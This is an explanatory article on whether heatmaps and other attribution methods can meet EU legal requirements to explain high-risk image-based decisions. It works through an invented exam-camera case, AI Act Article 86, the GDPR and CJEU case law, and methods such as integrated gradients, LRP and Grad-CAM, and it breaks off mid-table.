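# From heatmaps to readable reasons: explaining high-risk automated decisions made from images

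## Decisions made from images and the people who need reasons

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI models. Part of this research deals with images of people. A camera or scanner takes a picture, a model computes a score from it, and an organisation acts on the score. The usual explanation is a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that marks the regions that contributed most to the score.

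The quality of these explanations is also a legal matter in the European Union. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives some people affected by these systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Whether a heatmap can meet that standard depends on what the model computes and who has to use the explanation.

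### From pixels to a decision

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a score for a label, such as "phone" or "collapsed lung". To a computer, the picture is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue.

Most classifiers are neural networks, which process these numbers in layers. In a convolutional network, a long-established design for images, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of picture resembles the pattern of weights, for instance at an edge between dark and light. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond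 to larger and more intricate patterns. These internal responses are the model's features. They result from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels that people gave to a large set of example pictures. Engineers don't choose the features one by one, and a feature that helps with the task may or may not match something people have a name for, such as a phone.

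The last layer turns the features into one number. In the simplest design it multiplies each feature *h* by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 per cent chance only if the developer has checked that about 91 per cent of pictures with such a score show the thing in question.

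People set the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. A lower threshold catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam and ten of them cheat. A camera that flags nine of the ten, and also 2 per cent of the 990 honest candidates, will produce about 29 flags, about 20 of them against honest people. A fairly accurate system can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags when the behaviour is rare.

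A heatmap uses colour to show how much each part of an image contributed to the score. A separate calculation gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution, called an attribution, and software displays these numbers as colours. Most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, which are computed afterwards for models that were not built to produce explanations.

### The glucose meter and the chest X-ray

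The main example is an invented case in which a university watches its exam hall with a camera system bought from a company. The model gives each candidate a single score for prohibited behaviour, and the threshold is 0.80. One candidate scores 0.91, so the system flags her. The heatmap highlights her right hand, and the university annuls her paper. She has diabetes and was holding a glucose meter that she had permission to bring. The model's features for phones had responded to the meter because it was a small dark object with a lit screen.

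The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system of this kind, which uses facial recognition and object detection to monitor in-person exams for unauthorised devices.

The mistake may have caused the flag. A score of 0.91 corresponds to a *z* of about 2.31, and the threshold of 0.80 to about 1.39. If the phone features contributed more than the difference of about 0.92 to *z*, there would have been no flag without them.

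The heatmap shows none of this. It correctly shows that the region around her hand raised the score, but a phone, a crib note, a smartwatch or a hand signal to a friend could produce the same patch of colour. Each of those accusations needs a different answer. Her permit for the meter rebuts the claim that she was holding a phone, but not the claim that she was signalling to a friend, so a candidate who has only the heatmap has to guess which accusation to answer.

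The second case, also hypothetical, is a classifier that scores chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. A hospital doctor sees a high score and a heatmap highlighting the upper left of the chest. That region may contain the fine line of the lung's edge, which a radiologist would look for. It may also contain a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that had learned to respond to drains would do well on patients already under treatment but could miss untreated patients. Again, the heatmap shows the location but not what the model detected there.

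The doctor is much better placed than the candidate, though. If a heatmap doesn't help her, she can read the X-ray herself, examine the patient or order another scan. The candidate has no training in image analysis, and probably no access to the model, the footage or other people's scores.

### Three readers

The developer wants to find faults in the model. (The AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market.) One engineer may look at thousands of heatmaps and care little about any single one. If they repeatedly highlight hands when no phone is present, she has found a possible fault and can test for it with pictures of meters, calculators and wallets. An incomplete explanation is still useful to her because she can also run the model again on altered pictures.

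The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision, such as the university or the hospital. Its staff want to know whether to rely on the output about the person in front of them, and an invigilator may have half a minute to decide. The risk is that the explanation only makes the score look more reliable. The European Commission warns, in discussing lie-detection tools at borders, that an output can sway a human decision-maker through overreliance and "automation bias", the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. An invigilator needs an explanation that would let him notice an error. If it said that the system had detected a phone, for example, he could check the object on the desk.

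The affected person wants to know why the decision went against her and what she could say to change it. The explanation she receives has to state the accusation in terms she can answer with evidence. It also has to tell her what part the system played, because her complaint would be different if nobody had checked the camera's flag than if two invigilators had agreed with it. In the X-ray case, the affected person is the patient, who will usually hear the reasons from the doctor and may never see the heatmap.

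### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the university sends the candidate a letter saying that she "repeatedly glanced down at a phone", when the model scored only a single frame of video. An exam board would find the letter persuasive, since people do cheat this way. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model's calculation did not include a sequence of glances. The candidate would also have to explain eye movements that had nothing to do with the flag.

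If her score had instead come mainly from a strip of reflected light on the desk, because phones in the training pictures tended to lie near such reflections, a faithful heatmap would highlight the bare desk. It would look broken to an invigilator, who might ignore it or ask for a better one, but it would be much more useful to the developer than heatmaps over hands.

The heatmap in the original case is harder to classify. It is faithful, but only about location. It is plausible partly because the reader fills in what it leaves out. An invigilator who sees colour on a hand in an exam hall thinks of a phone. His guess happens to match the model's error, so a heatmap that is correct about the pixels strengthens a false belief about the candidate.

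An explanation can also be faithful to the model when the model is wrong about the scene. "The score rose because the model detected a phone in her right hand" would accurately explain the score, even though the candidate was holding a meter. This is the best explanation available to her because it identifies a specific mistake, which she can refute by putting the meter on the table.

To check faithfulness, one has to test the model itself, for example by masking the meter in the picture and seeing whether the score drops below 0.80. To check plausibility, one has to ask people. A survey in which invigilators say they like the heatmaps is evidence of their opinions, but it doesn't test how the model calculated the score.

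### Which image-based uses are high-risk

According to the European Commission, an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and border control. The second is to be a product regulated by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. This applies only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body. The table gives the main uses that can work on images. Its Annex III examples and exclusions come from guidelines that the Commission published as a draft for consultation in May 2026.

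| Use | Entry in the Act | Example | Close relative outside the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Annex III, 1(a) | Matching a fugitive's gait against station cameras | A border gate that compares a face only with the traveller's own passport chip |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Annex III, 1(b) | Sorting patients by stage of disease from the way they walk | Estimating a customer's age from a face |
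| Emotion recognition | Annex III, 1(c) | Police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" | Detecting a drowsy driver |
| Exam monitoring | Annex III, 3(d) | Detecting unauthorised devices in an exam hall | Watching school corridors for bullying |
| Video interviews | Annex III, 4(a) | Scoring an applicant's recorded answers | Software that only displays an applicant's work history |
| Lie detection at borders | Annex III, 7(a) | A credibility indicator from a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses | Transcribing the interview |
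| Recognising people at borders | Annex III, 7(d) | Liveness checks as part of identifying travellers | Checking a passport for forgery |
| Medical imaging | Annex I, through medical device law | The chest X-ray classifier | Device software that needs no third-party assessment |

The exam camera is on the list because Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". A system's purpose matters more than its technology, so the same camera in the cafeteria would fall outside that entry. An age estimate from a face is outside the biometrics entry, but the European Commission notes that it could become high-risk at a border if officials use it to assess the risk that a foreigner poses. The Commission also does not count a supermarket camera as biometric if it only detects whether a product goes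 into a basket or a bag, because that is object recognition. A shopper whom such a camera wrongly flags for theft has much the same grievance as the exam candidate, but the biometrics entry does not cover her case.

A provider cannot take a system off the list just by requiring a human to review its output. However, systems can be exempt if they do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improve on something a person has already done. The Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that a human proctor uses to confirm or dismiss an existing suspicion about a student. This example is questionable because systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and the same draft says that a border system does profile when it uses personal data to produce a risk flag for an individual traveller. A report that a student's behaviour is "consistent with cheating" seems no different.

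A use listed in Annex III can still be illegal. The current wording of *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law, and the Act itself bans some of them. The most important ban for cameras is on systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An exam camera may look for phones, but one that inferred anxiety from candidates' faces would be illegal, even if its decisions were well explained. The same ban applies to an employer who wants to score a job applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions. According to the European Commission, the ban does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, because these are physical states rather than emotions, and detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers a feeling from it.

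Medical imaging falls under the second route. Annex I covers medical devices, but according to the European Commission, a product covered there is high-risk only if it must also undergo a third-party assessment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires one for software that helps doctors diagnose serious conditions, so the X-ray classifier counts as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not change this. According to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that carry out these assessments, medical device law stayed in the section of Annex I to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly.

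That may change under a Commission proposal of December 2025, which the law firm Taylor Wessing says would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies and so has a stake in the outcome, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

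The high-risk rules are not yet in force for either case. *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so the candidate could invoke it against her university, but the patient would have to look to other law.

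## What EU law requires an explanation to do

The AI Act does not define "explanation". Five of its provisions require information about high-risk systems, each for a different recipient, so the technical file for an exam camera, the instructions for the invigilator and the reasons given to the candidate can be three separate documents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the GDPR right in some detail, but has not yet interpreted the AI Act's right to an explanation.

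### Documentation, instructions and oversight

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this file must describe the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results, and assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the output. Its readers are the supervising authorities and any outside body that must assess the product. Neither the university nor the candidate can demand the file under Article 11. Because it describes the system in general, it would not explain to them why one candidate scored 0.91. Small companies may use a simplified form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Digital Omnibus extended that option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

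Article 13 protects the deployer by requiring the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", any technical capability for explaining the output. A provider that offers heatmaps must therefore say so, but Article 13 does not expressly require heatmaps or any other explanation tool. It requires a result, which is that the deployer can interpret the output. A bare score of 0.91 for "prohibited behaviour" probably would not achieve this, since the university would not know which behaviour to look for.

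Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system while it runs be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The interpretation requirement refers to the tools and methods available, so again the Act leaves the choice of method open. An invigilator who has a "dismiss" button but no way to recognise a false alarm has only formal power to override the system. For remote biometric identification, but not for exam cameras, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

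Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. This requires only a notice, not an explanation, and a paragraph in the exam rules might be enough. The notice matters mainly because someone who doesn't know about the camera will not ask what part it played. A recital (an introductory paragraph that guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not binding) adds that the notice should mention the right to an explanation.

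### Article 86, phrase by phrase

Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, trace the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It was a late addition, as neither the Commission's original proposal nor the Council's position included a similar right. They call it the only right in the Act that belongs to affected persons in the strict sense. Wendehorst is not a neutral commentator, because she had proposed individual rights of this kind in an earlier opinion, which she and Dorffner credit with at least an indirect influence on Article 86.

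The right covers a decision "taken by the deployer", so the candidate addresses her request to the university, even though the university did not build the model and may know little about it. A candidate whom the camera flags but an invigilator clears on the spot probably cannot request an explanation under Article 86, because no decision has been taken.

Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171, which accompanies the article, narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the phrase more widely, to cover any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the result. They argue that the legislature must have wanted Article 86 to add something to the GDPR, which already dealt with fully automated decisions. On their reading, the candidate keeps her right to an explanation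 if an invigilator looked at the flag, agreed with it and signed the form. Her position would be weaker if two invigilators had independently reported her before anyone looked at the camera's output.

The output must come from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", excluding systems under point 2 of that annex, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. The exam camera meets this condition but the X-ray classifier does not, so a patient whose doctor wrongly sends her home after a low score has no right under Article 86 to know what part the score played. A product intended for emergency triage could qualify, since Annex III includes systems that set the order in which emergency patients receive care. Whether Article 86 applies could therefore depend on the purpose for which the provider sells the system, even when the type of model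 and the type of image are the same.

Lawyers have debated whether the Article 6(3) exemption for narrow or preparatory work also exempts a system from Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner think so, but only if the system is exempt at the provider's level. They argue that a deployer of a high-risk system could not refuse an explanation by claiming that it had used the system only for preparation, because otherwise it could defeat the right at will. This matters for exam halls, where a university might say that the camera only drew attention to the candidate and that its staff did the rest.

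The decision must also produce "legal effects" or affect the person to a similarly significant degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annulling an exam paper should meet this condition, particularly if the candidate loses her place on a course. The significance of the effect is assessed objectively, but the words "they consider" mean that the affected person judges whether it is harmful. The university could not refuse to explain the decision just because it believed it had respected her rights.

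If these conditions hold, the deployer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role would include telling her that the camera flagged her, who reviewed the flag, what they looked at and whether they could have overruled it. The main elements would at least include what the university accuses her of doing. Article 86 does not mention the model's internal calculation, and lawyers disagree about whether the main elements include the inputs that most influenced the output. According to Recital 171, the explanation should give affected persons a basis for exercising their rights.

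Two further paragraphs of Article 86 limit the right. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, creates exceptions or restrictions. A legislature could use this to keep some police or border decisions unexplained. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, so the GDPR is the first place to look when a decision is fully automated.

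### A right without a classification

The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave these provisions different starting dates. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delays in technical standards and national supervisory structures made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

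| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits directly | Start for the exam camera | Start for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and assessment bodies | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Provider | Human overseers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | 2 December 2027 | Not covered |
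| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026, if the camera already counts as high-risk | Not covered |

The condition in the last row arises because the postponed part of Chapter III includes Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk. People therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems 16 months before the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk applies.

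On one reading, the right is dormant. Only Article 6 confers the legal status of "high-risk", so no Annex III system has it until December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner's argument about exemptions, though written before the Omnibus, gives this reading some support. They stress that Article 86 requires the system to be high-risk, and that a use listed in Annex III is not enough.

The dormant reading seems more likely to prevail, although no court has decided the point. The argument for the opposite reading is that Parliament and the Council postponed three sections by name but left Article 86 alone, and that anyone can already check whether Annex III lists a use. A court might hesitate to treat a provision that already applies as if it had no effect, but the dormant reading only delays that effect. The Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, which in its original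 form exempted their operators unless the design later changed significantly. It would be odd if a university owed explanations for a camera in 2026 and then benefited from a grace period once the main rules began.

Lawyers' published advice on the Omnibus tends to discuss the dates in general terms. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies to check the date of each obligation separately rather than assume a blanket extension. A cautious university would conclude that it should be ready to answer requests now. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the postponed sections include the classification rules, but doesn't discuss what this means for Article 86.

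Even if the candidate could invoke Article 86 today, the university would struggle to answer her. It could not yet rely on Article 13 to get information from the camera's provider, and Article 26(11) would not yet require it to tell candidates about the camera. For now, she has a stronger claim under data protection law.

### The GDPR right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

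Article 15(1)(h) provides the information for such a challenge. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must disclose any automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. These provisions apply to images as well as credit records. Footage of an identifiable candidate is personal data, and using it to evaluate her behaviour is profiling under the GDPR.

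Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wendehorst and Dorffner report a widespread view that it did not apply if a human properly reviewed each case, even if the reviewer tended to follow the machine. The CJEU made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient drew strongly on it. A candidate could argue that the same is true of an exam camera whose flags invigilators almost always confirm. This would extend the ruling, though, because SCHUFA passed its scores to a separate company, whereas the university both runs the camera and makes the decision.

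If she loses that argument because the human review was genuine, Article 86 becomes important because it does not require a fully automated decision. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation, compares the two rights and finds that they complement each other despite their similar wording. The GDPR right concerns the logic of the automated processing, while Article 86 concerns the system's role in a procedure that may include people. Because of the subsidiarity clause, a candidate would use the GDPR for whatever it covers and Article 86 for the rest.

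For years, scholars disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Nannini reviews the debate in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*. Selbst and Powles, among others, derived a binding right from the phrase "meaningful information" and the safeguards around it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw only a right to general information about how a system works, partly because an explanation of a decision is explicitly mentioned only in a non-binding recital. The CJEU settled the main point in 2025 in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

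### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrets relieved it of any duty to disclose more than it already had.

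The company lost in 2019 because the Austrian court found that CK could not understand from the company's answer how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city authorities in Vienna refused, saying that the company had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to reveal.

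The expert's list included the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these statements, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The Vienna court had reason to want such checks, because CK had received information that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment sent to the phone company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The scoring company's account did not explain the decision, whatever the cause of this discrepancy.

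The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the specific result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the process that produced the result. A description of how credit scoring normally works would not be enough, and neither would a reconstruction of how the company could have reached the score. The Court added that the company would have to explain any difference between the assessment it had made and the result it had reported to CK.

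The Court reasoned partly from the different language versions of the GDPR, which variously describe the information as useful, relevant, important or intelligible. It treated these meanings as complementary. It relied even more on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

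The company could not meet this standard by handing over an algorithm. The CJEU ruled out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even an accurate formula could leave CK unable to tell which fact about her had mattered. The Court also did not accept complexity as an excuse. Selbst and Powles had earlier argued, in Nannini's summary, that the GDPR does not allow a controller to use a system it cannot explain. The CJEU did not go that far, but its ruling makes the controller responsible for finding an intelligible explanation.

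For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. CK might learn, for instance, that she would have passed with a different address but not with a different age. This was only a suggestion, so the ruling does not oblige every controller to provide counterfactuals.

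The suggestion is harder to follow with images because pixels, unlike the items in a credit file, have no names. Telling the exam candidate that she would have passed if 4,000 pixels had been lighter would be useless, so someone has to choose a change that means something to her. For example, the camera's provider could edit the meter in her hand out of the frame and report that her score would then have been 0.62, which would tell her that the meter was decisive. The edit has to be made with care, because a black patch over her hand might itself change the score.

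The expert's demand for a full list of scores also raised the question of whether an affected person must be able to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not adopt the list. It pointed out that people can check whether the underlying data are correct under the general right of access in Article 15, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. CK could also use that right to obtain the credit profile the company had actually produced. By the same reasoning, the exam candidate should be entitled to the video frame and her score, and the X-ray patient to her image and score, subject to the usual limits. The patient would then know the system's conclusion about her, but not the reasons for it.

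### Trade secrets

A camera company might object that an honest explanation would reveal how its product works. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU accepted that the GDPR right has to be balanced against trade secrets and the privacy of other people whose data the explanation might expose. A controller that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which does the balancing and decides how much the affected person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that German judges have since rejected a blanket defence as well.

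This arrangement separates explaining a decision from checking the explanation. The candidate needs a short explanation she can use. An expert who checks whether it is true may need the model, its thresholds and other candidates' scores, which a court can examine without publishing them. The CJEU's objection to formulas concerns what the affected person receives, so it does not prevent a judge from asking for the formula to check the company's account.

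### References to the Court and missing guidance

The CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 86 may come from a Bulgarian case. National courts can ask the CJEU how to interpret EU law by making a reference for a preliminary ruling, and the Sofia District Court has made several that concern automated systems.

*CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reports that the dispute in C-806/24 began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 applied to the company's automated calculation of his fees. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions. Several ask whether Article 86 entitles consumers to know which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice, and one asks whether a court may demand the source code. A ruling on these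 points would be valuable, but the case is poorly suited to producing one because Annex III has no entry for telephone billing. The Court could therefore resolve the Article 86 questions without saying what an explanation must contain.

The same court made another reference in the same dispute in July 2025 (C-502/25). The CJEU dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about the case or its reasons for asking. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), does not reproduce the questions, so it is unclear whether the Bulgarian judges had repeated those on Article 86. The dismissal was procedural, and the CJEU did not rule on the right to an explanation.

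A separate case, C-245/25, concerns two insurers and an expert witness who used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending and sets out ten questions. One is whether an expert must give a full account of the algorithm for every calculation. According to EU Law Radar, a yes would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while a no would let licence agreements determine how much anyone can explain. The method in Dun & Bradstreet Austria could ease this dilemma, since judges can inspect confidential material and pass on only what the parties need. Another question is whether a national court may seek a ruling on provisions that have entered into force but do not yet apply. The answer could affect people who want to test Article 86 before December 2027.

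Both cases have modest prospects. In May 2026, Smith (2026) treated C-806/24 and C-245/25 as undecided in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* and argued that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet". Smith also saw structural problems in both cases, apart from timing. The software in the insurance case may also fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities, and EU Law Radar notes that, read literally, this does not include a court-appointed expert.

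The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the guidance the Commission has published or must still publish lists no guidelines on Article 86. It covers prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, AI-generated content, high-risk classification and several management duties of providers. The technical standards that should help providers comply with the high-risk requirements are late, and even once published they will not specify what an affected person should receive. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the design requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. That presumption does not cover Article 86, which is a duty of the deployer.

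### Four tests for an explanation

Neither the legislature nor the CJEU has turned these requirements into a checklist. The four tests below summarize the texts and are not settled law.

1. The recipient can understand the explanation. Article 86 requires it to be clear, and the GDPR requires concise and plain language. Annex IV documentation would fail this test if the university simply forwarded it to the candidate.
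2. The explanation concerns this decision. Article 86 refers to the decision taken, and the CJEU to a specific result. A leaflet about how the camera recognises objects would fail, however well someone had written it.
3. The explanation is true to the procedure applied. This follows from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The letter about repeated glances at a phone would fail.
4. The explanation gives the person a basis for a challenge. Recital 171 states this purpose for Article 86, and the CJEU derived it from the right to contest a decision under the GDPR. "The system detected suspicious behaviour" would fail, because the candidate could not tell which behaviour to deny or justify.

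The third test has the weakest basis in the AI Act. The CJEU was interpreting the words "logic involved", which do not appear in Article 86, and a university could argue that it has to explain its decision rather than the model. The better view is that the test still applies, since an explanation that misdescribes what happened can hardly be meaningful or help anyone exercise their rights. The decision-making procedure under Article 86 can also include people. If an invigilator annulled the paper because he saw the heatmap and assumed that the candidate was holding a phone, a technically perfect explanation of the model would leave out his assumption, which the candidate would need to know about to contest the decision.

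## The case that a heatmap is enough

Providers can generate a heatmap for every flag an exam camera raises, at little cost and without anyone having to write an explanation. The argument for heatmaps is stronger than the glucose meter case suggests, because the colours come from a calculation on the model itself rather than someone's guess about it. The conclusions the colours can support depend on which calculation the provider chose.

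### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one input number changed slightly. For a model *F* and a pixel value *xᵢ*, it is

gradientᵢ = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

If the gradient is 0.002, raising the pixel's value by a small amount raises the score by about 0.002 times that amount. A computer can compute the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, so making a heatmap this way takes the least computation.

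However, a pixel can be essential to a score even if small changes to it make no difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has a single input, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises with *x* from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would drop to 0 without it. Similarly, once an exam camera's phone features reach their maximum response, slightly lightening or darkening the glucose meter could have no effect, and a gradient map may leave the meter uncoloured.

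Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the picture with a baseline *x′*, usually a black image. The computer fades from the baseline to the real picture and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the picture). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the exam camera gave a black image a score of 0.01, the attributions for the candidate's frame would add up to 0.90. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the calculation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

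The result depends on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. With a black baseline, the meter's black casing would get almost no colour and its lit screen could get a lot. Switching to a white baseline could colour the casing instead, and both maps would satisfy completeness.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed starting from the score and dividing it up backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The method is known as LRP. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies it to images of tissue, gives one version of the rule:

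Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that unit *j* has already received, zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to unit *j*, and ε is a constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, then with ε = 0 they receive 1.5 and 0.5. With ε = 1, which the tissue researchers used for their final layer, they receive 1.2 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 is lost. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the principle behind LRP, which is that the relevances in each layer add up to the score. With a positive ε, this holds only approximately.

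LRP maps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue, so a reader can see evidence against a label as well as for it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible picture can get different LRP maps, because the method depends on how each network is wired. A defender could reply that the university used one particular network to judge the candidate, and that the network's wiring is part of how it did so.

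### Grad-CAM by hand

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with a convolutional network's last convolutional layer instead of its pixels. Each feature in that layer has a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the feature responds at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map *Aᵏ* a weight, which is the average gradient of the score *y* (before squeezing) over the map's *Z* cells:

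αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

Suppose the exam camera has just two features and the grid has four cells. One feature responds to phones and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to pens and has a weight of −0.25, because a candidate holding a pen is less likely to be cheating.

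| Cell | Phone feature | Pen feature | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1 | 0 |
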